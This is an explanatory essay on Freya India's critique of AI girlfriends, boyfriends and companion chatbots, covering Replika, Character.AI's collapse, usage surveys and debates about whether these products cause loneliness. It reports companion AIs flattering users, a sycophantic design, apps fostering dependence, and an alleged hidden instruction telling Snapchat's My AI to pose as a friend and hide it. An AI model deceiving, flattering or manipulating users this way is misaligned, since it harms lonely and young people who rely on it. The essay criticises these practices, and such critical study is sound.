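# Freya India's critique of AI girlfriends, AI boyfriends and chatbot intimacy

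## Who is Freya India, and which products is she criticising?

Freya India is a British essayist who writes about girls, young women and the technology they grew up with. Since 2023 she has written several times about AI companions, which are chatbots that people use as a friend, confidant or romantic partner. Some are companion apps sold mainly for that purpose, such as Replika and Character.AI, while others are general assistants like ChatGPT. A chatbot that plays a romantic or sexual partner is usually called an AI girlfriend or AI boyfriend. India argues that these products offer an agreeable substitute for people and leave their users lonelier and less ready for real relationships.

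India came to the subject through social media. She was born in 1999, according to Kirkus Reviews' *GIRLS®*. In 2021 she began writing what became her first book, to "figure out why [she] felt so anxious and alone", as quoted in RealClearBooks' *The Internet and Its Discontents*. That October, Helen Pluckrose, for whom she had written essays at the magazine Areo, introduced her to the American social psychologist Jonathan Haidt. Haidt later quoted her in *The Anxious Generation*, where he blames a childhood spent on phones for much of young people's distress. She is now a staff writer for his newsletter, After Babel. Her own Substack newsletter, GIRLS, had over 50,000 subscribers in February 2026, according to TRIGGERnometry's *Freya India* (2026), a profile from a British interview show.

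India's first piece for After Babel, *Algorithms Hijacked My Generation. I Fear For Gen Alpha* (November 2023), describes a "conveyor belt", a mechanism that much of her later work relies on. A girl born in 1999 joins Instagram at 12, when it is mostly sunsets and candid pictures. A few years later she gets the photo-editing app Facetune and starts smoothing her skin. In 2016 Instagram replaces its chronological feed with a personalised one, and she begins to see the women who make her feel most insecure, followed by adverts for fillers and surgery. Each step is small enough to escape her notice. India traces the same path in mental health, from a first video about anxiety to self-diagnosis and adverts for medication. She grants that users have some say in what they watch, but thinks a 12-year-old is no match for a company with advanced AI and a commercial interest in her insecurities.

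In *GIRLS®* (2026), India generalises this argument. Companies sold products and procedures to earlier generations of women, but she argues that girls today have become the product. They display their lives on Instagram, advertise themselves on dating apps and manage themselves as personal brands, hence the trademark sign in the title. In a mixed review, Publishers Weekly described girls as "both the consumers and the consumed". Swift Press published the book in Britain on 26 February 2026 with the subtitle *Gen Z and the Commodification of Everything*. The American edition, from Henry Holt on 5 May, spells out "Generation Z".

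Hachette's description of *Girls* lists "fully customisable AI girlfriends" among the pressures on girls, which makes the chatbots their rivals. In the chapter "Disconnected", companies sell chatbots to girls themselves as a remedy for loneliness. The book's thesis fits this second case a little loosely, because a girl is on display on Instagram, whereas with an AI friend she is an ordinary customer buying an imitation of friendship.

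### Her writing on AI companions

India published the earliest of the relevant texts, "We Can't Compete With AI Girlfriends", on her own site on 19 September 2023, according to Best of AI's *We Can't Compete With AI Girlfriends* (2023), an automated digest. The essay is about what happens to women when men can design their own girlfriends. Haidt wrote two months later that it had "haunted" him.

"We Live In Imaginary Worlds" followed on 21 October 2024, according to the dates in After Babel's *Voices of Gen Z*. In this After Babel essay, India extends her criticism from AI partners to influencers and personalised feeds. She treats them all as stand-ins for contact with real people and calls them "imaginary worlds". She had explored a related theme that July in "Aren't You Lonely?", an essay about friendship as one more joyless thing to do on a screen.

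Two other pieces are loosely related to the topic. *Avoiding the Automation of your Heart* (2025) consists of eight letters she exchanged with the blogger Gurwinder in March 2025, on how to keep one's agency amid automation and how to reconnect with other people. *You Have To Be Human* (India, 2026), an After Babel essay of 4 February, discusses AI in general, mainly in relation to work, writing and character. In a passage on the "fawning, flattering responses" of chatbots, she complains that people have started to talk the same way, approving of everything and judging nothing.

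The chapter "Disconnected" came out with the book three weeks later. It traces the products marketed to lonely girls, from apps that help them find friends to chatbots that pose as friends. The conservative Christian blogger Bill Muehlenberg reproduces several pages of it in *Girls, Relationships, AI and Simulations*.

The latest text is India's Washington Post article, which compares AI partners with online pornography and the campaign to rid it of stigma. Its title is almost certainly "Don't let AI teach young people about romance", and it probably appeared on 29 May 2026. That title is used in a summary by the Wheatley Institute, a research centre at Brigham Young University in Utah (*Don’t Let AI Teach Young People About Romance*), and in a press notice from the Survey Center on American Life, a polling group (Shields, 2026, *Don’t let AI teach young people about romance*), which dates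 it 29 May. The article cites the Wheatley Institute's report on AI romance, which came out on 19 May according to KSL NewsRadio's *Secret soulmates?* (2026).

Other writers at After Babel share India's concerns about AI companions. Haidt and his colleague Zach Rausch opened a series there on social chatbots by warning that parents, legislators and courts had let social media companies experiment on children. They said After Babel should help prevent a repeat while AI companions are still in their early stages.

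### How a companion app works

India describes Replika more fully than any other app. It launched in November 2017 and had 2 million users by the following January, though it could then do little more than ask simple questions and make generic conversation. Early chatbots matched keywords or followed scripts. Large language models instead compose new text from patterns learned in vast amounts of writing. ChatGPT brought this technology to the general public in 2022, and companies soon saw that a program able to sustain a long conversation could pass for a friend.

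A new user begins by creating the companion. In Replika, users choose a body and then adjust the personality with traits such as "Shy", "Confident" or "Caring". A journalist who tried the app for Michigan Public (2025) named her AI boyfriend Javier, made him a yoga instructor, and gave him tousled brown hair and a dry wit to match her own.

India writes that Replika uses machine learning to pick up the user's personality and preferences, and that it remembers everything the user says. A worry mentioned on Monday can therefore come up again on Thursday, as it would with an attentive friend. Early conversations can still be dull. In The Free Press' *What My AI Boyfriend Taught Me About Love*, a chatbot named Alex asks about favourite colours and superpowers, and the user finds the exchange bland and not much fun.

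Replika promises someone to talk to "24/7" in its App Store description, and advertises a friend with "no judgment, drama, or social anxiety involved". Unlike a human friend, who may be asleep, busy or annoyed, Replika lets the user decide when a conversation starts and stops, and the user has no obligations between conversations.

Replika users must pay for a Pro subscription to set their relationship status to "Romantic Partner". Subscribers can also choose among accents, and can role-play during voice calls and augmented-reality calls, which place the avatar in a view of the user's own room. Mozilla's *Replika* (2024), a privacy review, found that the upgrade also opened up new topics of conversation. A subscription cost $74 a year when The Free Press tried it. According to Replika's own figures, reported by The Washington Times (2025), 60% of paying users describe the relationship as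 romantic.

Freya India cites more than 30 million registered Replika users in 2025, up from 10 million in 2023, and reported revenue of $14 million a year. At $74 each, that revenue amounts to about 190,000 subscriptions, well under 1% of registered accounts. This rough estimate ignores discounts and other purchases, but it suggests that most people who sign up never pay. A company in this position would care so much about attachment because its income depends on the small group of users who grow fond enough of a chatbot to pay to upgrade the relationship.

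Muldoon and Parke (2025) make a related point in *Cruel companionship*. They argue that some AI companions deepen dependence at the expense of users' wellbeing, because people become attached to an algorithm that cannot meet their emotional needs.

The basic offer has changed little. *I created an AI boyfriend. He was charming — and deeply troubling* (Marigold and Logel, July 2026) describes how Denise Marigold, a relationship researcher, subscribed to Replika Pro. With the approval of her husband of 20 years, she chose the avatar of an attractive middle-aged man, named it Nate and chatted with it for several weeks.

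### Beyond the companion apps

India's criticism extends well beyond Replika. In 2023 the messaging app Snapchat gave its users My AI, a cartoon alien that runs on ChatGPT. India says it reached around 750 million people, mostly young, but that figure counts everyone who received the feature, not just those who confide in it. She also repeats a Reddit post whose anonymous writer claimed to have extracted My AI's hidden instructions, including an order to pretend to be the user's friend and not to admit it. India rightly says "allegedly", because chatbots can invent an answer when asked for their instructions, and a screenshot cannot show whether the answer is real.

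Some of the products are for young children. TalkiePal offers an AI friend to those aged 4 to 12, and Heeyo lets children as young as 3 design their own, such as a cat or a dinosaur. The 2024 essay adds the Friend necklace, a wearable chatbot that its makers advertise as "always listening", and SocialAI, a private social network where every follower is a bot and users can fill their feeds with "fans" and "cheerleaders". It also covers AI therapists and virtual-reality headsets for lonely pensioners.

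Because India criticises such a range of products, a finding about people who pay for an AI girlfriend may not hold for a teenager who jokes with a cartoon alien chatbot. She often moves between the two within a page.

### How many people use them

For data on teenagers, India relies on a 2025 survey of 1,060 Americans aged 13 to 17 by Common Sense Media, an American nonprofit that advises families on media. The survey asked about AI as a digital friend or character for personal conversation. Belshaw notes in *Well, the genie is out of the bottle on AI friends* that it excluded use as a tool or search engine. More than 70% had tried an AI companion, and 52% were regular users.

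"Regular" use here meant only several times a month, as nss magazine reports, and only about 13% of teenagers chatted with a companion every day. Around a third had used one for "social interaction and relationships", a category that includes conversation practice and role-play as well as friendship and romance. The share of American teenagers with anything like an AI friend or partner must therefore be far below the 70% that opens India's paragraph. India reports all of these figures, and adds that boys were slightly more likely than girls never to have used a companion.

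Adults outside her generation also use AI for companionship. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), a survey by the Imagining the Digital Future Center at Elon University in North Carolina, found that 27% of American adults who use the internet had done so in the six months to May 2026. The figure was 36% for those aged 18 to 29 and 38% for those aged 30 to 49. More men than women had done so, by 30% to 24%. This definition of companionship is also loose, as it includes entertainment and relationship advice alongside romantic conversation, according to Elon University's *Elon research on Americans’ use of AI companions*.

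Romantic use is less common. In the Post, India cites the Wheatley Institute's *Secret Soulmates*, a report based on data from 2,431 Americans aged 18 to 30. Of those who were dating, engaged or married, 15% regularly used a chatbot that simulates a romantic partner.

### What has become of Character.AI

Character.AI, where users talk to invented or famous characters, is the other large companion app in India's chapter, but her account of it quickly became outdated. She describes a growing company, valued at around $1 billion in 2023, with some 20 million registered users and 3.5 million daily users by 2024. The Economist's *A new industry of AI companions is emerging* also gives a figure of 20 million, but for monthly active users, which is a much stronger claim than registered users. It adds that Google hired away the founders in a $2.7 billion deal.

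In January 2026 Character.AI agreed to settle lawsuits from families, some of them over the deaths of children who had used the service. It announced its bankruptcy on 12 October, as Futurism reported that month in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*. Users' chats were arguably both the most valuable and the most intimate thing it had left to sell, and 42 state attorneys general objected to their sale, according to TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats* (November 2026).

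A buyer won the platform at auction in early December with a bid of just over $32 million, about a thirtieth of its 2023 valuation, but a court has yet to approve the sale. The company says in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (December 2026) that the service will stay open and that the new owner will receive adult users' data, but not the accounts or data of under-18s.

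## What does she say AI partners do to women and men?

India's 2023 essay, "We Can't Compete With AI Girlfriends", is mainly about women who may never use a companion app, but it starts with the men who do. On Replika, Eva AI or Dream Girlfriend, a man can design the body and personality of an AI girlfriend that will support him and never judge him. Haidt wrote of "proportions and personalities unobtainable by real women" when he introduced India's conveyor-belt essay two months later.

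Best of AI summarises the rest of the argument. Women feel pressure to compete with these figures and grow more insecure. India expects more cosmetic surgery and more body dysmorphia, a distressing preoccupation with flaws in one's own appearance. Men get used to a partner who always approves of them. India allows that AI girlfriends may not replace real relationships in general, but she thinks some men will give up real intimacy for something instant, and others will judge real women by the app's standards and be disappointed.

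India's argument is weakest when it moves from AI girlfriends to cosmetic surgery. Her conveyor-belt essay describes young women asking surgeons to make them look like Snapchat filters, but those women had been looking at filtered faces on their own phones for years. Most women will never see the AI girlfriend on a man's phone, so the new beauty standard has to reach them some other way, through adverts, gossip or how men treat them.

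The claim about men is easier to illustrate. Marie Claire's *AI Girlfriends Are Rewriting Romance—and Rewinding Feminism* quotes Alex, 28, who calls his relationship with his AI girlfriend, Gill, "stress and drama-free". He can unload his day on her without feeling guilty. Erik, 25, fits both halves of India's forecast. He finds the misunderstandings of human relationships "too much to handle" for now. After his studies he would like a human girlfriend who accommodates his AI one, but he doubts he would need a human if the AI could have a body.

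A few enthusiasts in a magazine cannot show how common such men are, and some users had no relationship to give up. Hadero (2024) interviewed a man named Carrier, whose illness makes dating hard, about his AI girlfriend, Joi. "I know she's a program," he said, but the feelings were still good. India's question about everyone else is still being asked. In *AI 'girlfriends' make me fear for future of humanity*, the Irish Examiner columnist Richard Hogan (2026) asked what will happen to girls who date boys who have just left a long relationship with an AI girlfriend.

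### Can a woman compete with software?

India ended her essay hoping that people would reject artificial perfection, but fearing the damage in the meantime. She wrote that women's "only hope" is "that most men will want something human enough to resist".

Julian Kwasniewski quotes that line in Crisis Magazine's *AI “Girlfriends” Prove Modern Men Don’t Think Women Are Human* (2024), and rejects the idea of a competition. He argues that contestants must have something in common, which is why nobody makes frogs play basketball and no film character can race Jesse Owens. A woman has a body, a will and a history, whereas an AI girlfriend has an account with a timestamp. People can compare their sexual attractiveness, but only superficially, so every real woman "has already won". Kwasniewski thinks that anyone who speaks of competition equates a woman with an algorithm. If that equation stands,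 he says, feminism has failed to convince tens of millions of men that women are human.

Kwasniewski is right that software is not a woman, but India's argument doesn't need it to be, because very different things can compete for a person's time, as television does with sleep. The superficial comparison he allows is the one India expects to hurt. A girl who asks a surgeon for the face in a Snapchat filter presumably knows that the filter isn't a person. Hearing that she has already won may console her, but it won't change how her boyfriend spends his evenings. Kwasniewski's charge against men also goes too far, because Erik can find people tiring without doubting that women are human. Kwasniewski closes by hoping that other men agree with him about women, so he, like India, relies on men's good sense.

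A better reply to India would be that men don't want what the apps offer. The Blaze's *More people want romance with robots and cartoons* reports this reaction to a viral article that asked how real women would compete with "infinitely personalizable" ones. Most people in the writer's circle were sceptical, because they thought perfection and customisation were not what made romance romantic. Like India's argument, this reply is at least about what men want.

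What people expect of each other could still change slowly. An article from The Conversation suggests that if AI companionship becomes common enough, people may come to value availability and responsiveness in a partner over other parts of love. This would fill the gap in India's argument by explaining how AI girlfriends could affect a woman who has never seen one. She would then feel pressure to be more patient rather than better looking.

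### The comparison with pornography

In her 2026 Washington Post article, India writes that she is not surprised that AI companions are popular among young adults, and calls this "a predictable step" for people who grew up with online pornography. The Wheatley Institute recounts her argument that people hid their pornography use from their partners, while others ignored or mocked anyone who worried about it. Some then celebrated pornography, tried to remove its stigma and recommended it as healthy for individuals and couples. India now hears similar arguments for AI companions.

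"Fighting the stigma around pornography did not free my generation," she writes. Her evidence is a list of troubles:

- Young people date far less, and have far less sex, than earlier generations did at their age.
- Fewer teenage girls say they want to marry than at any time in the past 30 years.
- Erectile dysfunction is increasingly common among young men.
- Young women increasingly expect infidelity.
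- Pornography use is associated with cheating and with lower relationship quality.

Only the last of these is a finding about pornography. The others are trends from the years when pornography spread, but smartphones, social media and dating apps spread in those years too. India says only that AI companions "may have similar consequences", but by calling the troubles on her list "consequences" she assumes that pornography caused them. Her only evidence about AI itself is the Wheatley Institute's finding that regular users of AI partners were less likely to be in a stable relationship.

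Psychiatric Times (2026) treats the decline in dating as part of the explanation for AI romance. Young people already date less, have less sex and put off long-term relationships, and many find romance more risky than rewarding. Chatbots appeal to them because they seem to offer intimacy without the effort. On this account, the decline is little evidence of what AI romance will do. Both accounts could be partly true if lonely people turn to chatbots and then date even less.

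The comparison between AI partners and pornography is most convincing for people who don't use the product. The Catholic Herald (2026), reviewing *GIRLS®*, reports India's view that women are overwhelmingly uninterested in pornography, but that their boyfriends and husbands probably watch it and the relationships suffer. The 2023 essay makes the same argument about AI partners. Some customers also make this comparison. John, a man in his forties with two AI girlfriends, told Marie Claire that it was "just like porn, but even better".

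Maria Kuznetsova, a Russian human rights expert and a fellow at Harvard's Carr Center, also compares AI companions with pornography, but her main concern is aggression towards women. Since anyone can build a custom companion with open-source tools, she thinks it is crucial to stop violent practices from becoming widely accepted.

The comparison with pornography is weaker when it comes to how people use an AI partner day to day. In The New York Times' *She Is in Love With ChatGPT* (2025), a nursing student called Ayrin uses her AI boyfriend, Leo, for erotica, but also asks it what to eat, gets it to quiz her on anatomy and complains to it about her three part-time jobs. When a co-worker showed her pornography during a night shift, she turned to Leo for comfort. A film could not have given her this help. A human partner who tolerates pornography might well mind a confidant more, so India's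 analogy may understate the emotional threat. A symptom like erectile dysfunction is also a poor guide to the effects of an app that many people open to talk.

### Stigma as a sales strategy

India distrusted campaigns against stigma before she took an interest in AI partners. In *The Self and the Soul*, an interview in The Upheaval, she says that much of today's therapy and empowerment is "just a marketing strategy", and gives the fight against mental health stigma as her example. She says people constantly hear that medication is stigmatised, yet antidepressant prescriptions for British children aged 5 to 12 rose by more than 40% between 2015 and 2021.

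In the chapter "Disconnected" she applies this to Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta. He said on a podcast in 2025 that the average American has fewer than three friends but wants about 15. He thought AI would probably not replace in-person friendship, but said that many people don't have the connection they want. He granted that such products might carry "a little bit of a stigma" for now, and guessed that society would eventually find the words to explain why the people who use them are "rational". In the pages that Muehlenberg reproduces, India comments that "stigma is starting to sound like a powerful sales strategy", and adds drily that girls seem to have more awareness to raise.

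India slightly overstates what Zuckerberg said. She introduces his words by saying that he considers stigma the biggest barrier to AI friends, but the passage she quotes mentions only "a little bit" of stigma. She is right, though, that he has something to sell. Her criticism of a technology boss by name also counts against a complaint by Tisya Mavuram (2026), who reviewed the book for The American Prospect and found India far harsher on divorce, hookup culture and pornography than on technology companies.

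Still, a seller's motive doesn't show whether a stigma is deserved. Companies that make hearing aids would also like their customers to feel less embarrassed. India needs separate evidence that AI partners do harm. There is also a tension with her objection that people hid pornography from their partners. People hide things partly because they are ashamed of them, so if AI partners remain shameful, more of the people who have one will presumably keep quiet about it.

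AI companions still carry a stigma. Match Group, which owns Tinder and Hinge, surveyed 1,000 singles about what puts them off a date, and they overwhelmingly objected to AI companions, according to Katie Couric Media's *The Real Problem With AI Companions*. Tait (2026) reports in *We interviewed AI girlfriends. Here’s what they said about their partners* that the software company Norton found in January 2026 that 67% of online daters worldwide were open to dating a chatbot. The two results are compatible, since people may be curious about a chatbot themselves and still dislike a date having one. Match also has a commercial reason to publicise its result, because AI partners compete with its apps.

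In March 2026 the actor Zach Braff denied a rumour that he was in a relationship with a chatbot. Salon's *Big tech wants you to give up on dating humans* (2026) reports the denial and suggests that the industry may have brought the stigma on itself by treating mass job losses and economic upheaval as minor obstacles on the way to its own utopia.

The stigma falls mostly on people with AI companions, not on executives. Yurina Noguchi, a 32-year-old Japanese woman who held a wedding with her AI partner, received what she called "cruel words". *Negotiating Relationships with ChatGPT* (2026) draws on more than 41,000 Reddit posts and comments, 43 survey responses and 13 interviews with people who have AI companions. The communities it studied disliked even the word "user", which they felt belittled their experience. India's remark about sales strategy is a fair criticism of Zuckerberg, but it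 is little help to someone in Noguchi's position.

### From rivals to customers

By the time of *GIRLS®*, India had shifted her attention from the chatbots men buy to the ones girls buy, though she still had her earlier worry.

In the chapter "Disconnected", India discusses Facetune, the app with which her generation learned to smooth their skin in photos. Facetune now markets its AI assistant as a friend and promises girls that "perfect photos are just a friendly chat away". A girl who worries about her face can get both photo editing and companionship from the same app.

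The book's picture of the market is more accurate than the essay's. Best of AI's summary describes most users of AI girlfriends as men, but women were already using the same apps to create boyfriends. About half of Replika's users in 2023 were women, although its adverts mostly showed attractive female avatars. The following summer, Axios' *The AI boyfriend business is booming* (2024) reported that a growing number of women found a chatbot's imitation of empathy more dependable than many human partners' support.

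Once women have AI boyfriends, men face a version of the competition India described in 2023. *The Bots That Women Use in a World of Unsatisfying Men*, an Atlantic article from January 2026, quotes a Reddit user who asked whether anyone else had lost interest in dating real men after using AI. She got 74 replies. One woman doubted that real men had "the conversational skill that my AI has". The writer Katherine Dee suspects that AI boyfriends will be a harder problem than AI girlfriends.

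### What women with AI boyfriends say they gain

Women often explain why they have an AI boyfriend by first describing a bad experience with men. The Free Press interviewed Karolina Pomian, a 28-year-old from Poland, for *Meet the Women with AI Boyfriends*. She had sworn off men after a frightening date in college. On Character.AI she grew fond of Pinhead, a character from the *Hellraiser* horror films, and said good morning to him every day. She compares the relationship to reading romance novels, which people enjoy even though they know the stories are untrue. Anna, who is in her late 40s, turned to AI after an abusive relationship left her with little interest in dating. She thinks women will gain more than men from AI partners because women want someone to listen, whereas men "seem to care more about generating hot pictures".

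Anna is a little unfair to men, because Alex values Gill partly for being someone he can tell about his day. But her account does show what the 2023 essay leaves out by focusing so heavily on beauty. Rosanna Ramos, the subject of New York Magazine's *The Man of Your Dreams*, gave her Replika partner sky-blue eyes and regular manicures. She likes being in control and says she has never been more in love.

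Other women did not set out to design a partner. Vera, a 44-year-old from Massachusetts, began using AI to count the calories in her dogs' food. In November 2025, she and a customised version of the chatbot Claude declared their love for each other. "It just kind of happened," she told Tait.

India would probably answer that many of these women are afraid. In an interview with Brad Wilcox, in *Move Toward What You Fear*, she says her generation has a "chronic, generational fear of abandonment" and will not risk love. She also thinks fear and suspicion now ruin far more relationships than too much trust does. This may well describe some young women, but Pomian and Anna had learned their caution from particular men. To change their minds, India would have to show that the next man is worth the risk, and a general case for courage can't do that. Mavuram complains that the book has no examples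 of India talking to young women directly. This omission matters here because the women's reasons are the strongest evidence against her.

Some of the testimony is less favourable to the chatbots. In a passage that Muehlenberg reproduces, the New York Times describes Phoebe Zhang, a young Chinese woman who has never been on a date with a person but went on more than 200 with AI boyfriends in a year. She is happier, and her friends can see it. But she also wonders how she is "supposed to date in real life in the future", which is India's worry too.

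### Is an AI partner a threat to a human one?

Kate Lindsay, who writes the internet-culture newsletter Embedded, argues that an affair with a chatbot is not cheating, because a dictionary definition of unfaithfulness is sexual relations with another person and a chatbot is not a person. She also quotes the couples therapist Orna Guralnik, who says the feelings may be real although the relationship is not, and compares it to children playing with dolls.

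Lindsay's defence of AI affairs and Kwasniewski's attack on AI girlfriends both start from the premise that a chatbot isn't a person, and both have the same weakness. A woman whose husband confides in a chatbot every night may accept that premise and still feel that she has lost him. The second half of Lindsay's definition of cheating is about breaking "a previous promise or understanding", and a couple can have an understanding about software too. She seems to see the difficulty, because she goes on to ask whether an AI relationship might be a betrayal even if it isn't cheating.

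Some couples manage well. Pomian later met a human boyfriend on Reddit, and he doesn't mind that she still talks to chatbots when she is lonely. In other couples, someone turns to a chatbot because the relationship is already in trouble. Coralie Kraft writes in *They Fell in Love With A.I. Chatbots — and Found Something Real* that some people took AI lovers during hard times in their marriages. One woman in the Atlantic article, whose husband hardly spoke to her any more, joked that ChatGPT was the only reason he was "not buried in the yard".

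For some people, AI relationships do compete with human ones. William Haseltine's *How People Are Finding Love in Artificial Minds* summarises a study of the Reddit forum r/MyBoyfriendIsAI, where many members find validation and comfort. A smaller but significant group struggled to divide their time between the AI and the people in their lives, and a few felt disoriented when they went back to talking to humans.

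## Why does she think an agreeable machine leaves people lonelier?

India thinks an AI companion comforts people just enough to stop them looking for real company. She makes this argument in "We Live In Imaginary Worlds", her October 2024 essay for After Babel, and returns to it in the chapter "Disconnected".

### From friendship apps to chatbots

Both texts look back to the friendship apps of the 2010s. In the pages Muehlenberg reproduces, India recalls Bumble BFF and Hey! Vina, a kind of "Tinder for girl friends". She thought little of them because meeting someone in person was always "one more swipe or premium package away", but they did at least promise a meeting. AI companions such as Replika no longer do, since the user can never meet them in person.

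The book also covers companies that offered girls a community instead of a friend. Facetune, TikTok and even Pornhub used the word "community" in marketing slogans that The Gospel Coalition quotes from the chapter. India calls this community "only simulated". She adds that the companies that hollowed out friendship now "have the nerve to sell us their substitutes". This fits Meta, which owns Instagram and whose head has spoken favorably of AI friends, but not Replika, which had no earlier business in friendship.

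### Loneliness as a reason to go out

India dwells on how much control the new products give their users. The companion app Eva AI tells customers to "control it all the way you want to". The Friend necklace gradually develops a personality to suit its owner's, and the bots on SocialAI "never ignore or challenge us". None of these companions can turn the user down. India admits that children in the real world get rejected and sometimes injured, but says they also "feel loved and alive and connected". She doesn't explain how the risk of rejection is related to feeling loved, but presumably being liked means more when the other person could have said no.

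India treats loneliness rather like hunger, as unpleasant but useful. She wants people to "feel it enough that we are forced to do something". Someone who vents to a therapy bot or flirts with an AI boyfriend dulls the feeling and stays home. India says loneliness is "too lucrative" for the companies to cure, since they can keep selling to that person for as long as it lasts.

India expects a chatbot to cheer someone up for an evening, but she claims that in the months afterwards the person makes no friends because they never felt bad enough to try. In "Disconnected" she goes further and says that "the more we simulate connection, the lonelier we seem to feel". In support, she argues that her generation is both the most connected in history and the loneliest, and that many women her age have noticed that the substitutes don't work. But a generation can be lonely for several reasons, and according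 to Jewish Journal, the same chapter also discusses what divorce does to children, including the fear that lasting love doesn't exist.

The comparison with hunger also fails for people who have been lonely for years. They have had plenty of motive to go out, but they may lack confidence, good health or anyone nearby, and feeling lonelier won't give them any of these.

India's point about profit is also somewhat overstated. In the book she takes the comments under an advert for the Friend necklace as a sign of demand, and notes that its maker had raised $8.5 million. Mavuram replies that a year after the advert the company had sold only about 1,000 necklaces, and that New Yorkers had written mocking graffiti on its subway posters. That company did not profit much from loneliness, but the incentive India describes is real, because a company that relies on subscriptions loses money when a customer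 makes friends and cancels.

A less agreeable companion would meet only part of India's objection. Alex Cardinell, who runs the companion app Nomi.AI, told Axios that sycophancy, the habit of affirming whatever the user says, is the hardest problem in companion AI. The same article, *AI companions are filling the human connection gaps* (2026), quotes a woman called Kay, who says her AI husband, Jack, is usually agreeable but "isn't afraid to tell me no". Kay may get some practice at arguing and making up, but Jack can't leave her, and she doesn't have to leave the house to see him. Even a quarrelsome companion could dull her loneliness if it were good company.

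### Shy children and imaginary friends

India describes herself as a reserved and withdrawn child. She cut out paper figures, wrote and bound her own stories, and drew maps of the worlds she made up. She and her friends spent hours after school writing songs and designing the album covers. A child today can get the story from ChatGPT and the song from an AI song maker. India objects partly because this kills the imagination, but writing songs was also something she did with other people. Her own invented world "wasn't trying to drag me anywhere", whereas today's children have imaginary friends that are used to sell them things.

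She worries most about shy children who struggle to make friends and may have hard lives to escape from. They grow up hearing one promise of belonging after another, and each leads them further into a fake world.

She says that American children's creativity scores have been falling since the 1990s, perhaps partly because children now depend on companies to be creative for them. Her evidence for this is thin, since most of the fall came before ChatGPT existed.

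Three days after India's essay, the internet culture reporter Katherine Dee gave a clearer account in UnHerd (2024) of what might go wrong. A child with a teddy bear controls the whole game, gets bored, and looks for other children because they are more fun. A chatbot is as responsive as a playmate, but it doesn't "push back" on bad behaviour as another child would. If Dee is right, the chatbot removes the boredom that used to send children to each other. This would also explain why India is so keen for children to be bored.

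Dee was writing about Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old with Asperger's syndrome and anxiety who became infatuated with a Character.AI chatbot and died by suicide in February 2024. He wrote in his journal that he liked staying in his room, where he felt more at peace and more connected to the chatbot. He was much like the children India worries about, though one death cannot show what usually happens to shy children. Dee saw his case as part of a wider retreat into fantasy, which includes people who try to travel mentally to other realms without a chatbot.

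India also counts influencers as imaginary friends. Nursery workers say children are too busy with their iPads to have invisible playmates, but she argues that children have more of them than ever, because they laugh along with YouTubers and eat dinner with influencers they will never meet. These are parasocial relationships, one-sided attachments to people who don't know them. She even asks how a real influencer differs from a computer-generated one, since "it's all a hallucination in my head anyway".

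By the time of the book she had found a difference between influencers and chatbots, and wrote that "at least influencers were real people". For a lonely viewer, a bigger difference is that a chatbot replies. It can ask how the viewer's day went, and so take over more of what a friend does than an influencer can.

### Three separate claims

Readers can easily conclude from India's work that AI companions take time from friends, spoil people for real partners and leave them unable to get on with anyone. She makes some of these claims more plainly than others, and each needs its own evidence.

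India argues most openly that machines displace other people in users' lives. She writes that children are swapping free play for screen time, and that people who play with imaginary friends are "distracted from doing anything" about their loneliness. The Federalist's *How Social Media Created A Lost Generation Of Girls* (2026), an admiring review, argues that so much time online leaves little for friendship. In the book, India mentions a Reddit user who claimed to have spent 13 hours straight on Character.AI. But her argument is as much about motive as about hours, since even ten minutes with a chatbot could be enough to stop someone ringing a friend.

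In 2023, she predicted that some men would judge real women by the standards of an app. Christianity Today's *Gen Z Women Are Not Commodities* (2026) quotes a related line from the book, in which girls compare themselves with "AI-generated women". In "We Live In Imaginary Worlds", India says a man can have an AI girlfriend who laughs at all his jokes, and leaves readers to infer how he will get on with a woman who doesn't.

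The idea that people lose the ability to relate to others is mostly an inference. India writes in the essay that some young people "have never known true friendship", but this describes a lack of experience rather than a skill eroded by a chatbot. She comes closer in a passage quoted in The American Conservative's *Did Social Media Kill Girlhood?*, where she says her generation had "so few opportunities to practice selflessness". She attributes this to a lack of neighbours, obligations and lasting bonds, and does not mention AI. The headline of her Washington Post article goes further, warning against letting AI teach young people about romance, but editors usually write headlines.

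The three need not occur together. A woman with an AI boyfriend might see her friends as often as before but have less patience with them.

### Katherine Dee's case that companions are a symptom

In an essay for The Blaze, Dee says she thinks AI partners are a symptom of isolation, whereas some critics believe they cause it. She names no author, so this is not a reply to India. She argues that people who enjoy erotic role-play with a chatbot rarely give up a human partner for it, and that those without a partner probably can't find one. She calls the chatbot a "proxy" for the person they would rather have.

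Dee takes her best example from a 2007 article by the sociologist Sherry Turkle. Staff at a rehabilitation centre had mistreated Turkle's friend Richard, who was severely disabled. One of them had dragged him by his tubes. He knew a robot would never do that, yet he preferred the cruel carer, who "had a story" that he could find out about. He told Turkle that anyone in his position looking for a robot was really looking for a person and couldn't find one.

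Dee also points out that text-based role-play and dating simulations have existed for years without replacing the desire for human company. This is weaker evidence, because a dating simulation can't discuss the player's bad day at work. Her distinction between people who can't find a partner and people who don't want one is also too sharp. Karolina Pomian and Anna, who told The Free Press about their AI boyfriends, had met men but lost interest in them after being frightened or abused.

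India and Dee agree more than they seem to. Following Haidt and Rausch, India dates the loss of local community to the mid-1960s, when television, shopping malls and falling church attendance began to loosen the ties between neighbours. She writes that imaginary worlds are so powerful because many young people "have never known the real thing". So India, like Dee, thinks the isolation came first. The American Conservative's reviewer asks whether corporations alone hollowed out community. In 2024 India plainly thought they had not, although her line in the book about hollowed-out friendships reads as if they had. She and Dee also agree that the relief is brief. Dee calls it "a temporary salve for loneliness", and India says that it dulls the feeling "for a moment".

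India and Dee disagree about whether the relief does harm. India thinks AI companions work like painkillers for a toothache. The painkillers don't cause the decay, but someone who takes them for a year instead of seeing a dentist may lose the tooth. Dee's answer, in effect, is that most people who use AI companions have no better remedy available. Both could be right about different people, since a shy teenager in a large school has many possible friends nearby and Richard did not.

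### What should a lonely person do instead?

India advises people to decline any cure for loneliness that comes on a screen, and to organise something in person this week. She suggests a Phone-Free Friday with the family, a block party or a play club. She says parents should let children get bored enough to build dens and invent their own games. She also says lonely people should tell someone they are lonely, and ask whether they feel it too.

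In the book she also recommends living more privately, caring for others and having faith, though "not necessarily religious faith". In *We have absolutely everything, except the few things humans need*, Moore sums up the sources of this advice as family, community and religion. Angelus News reports India's warning that apps are no substitute for going to church.

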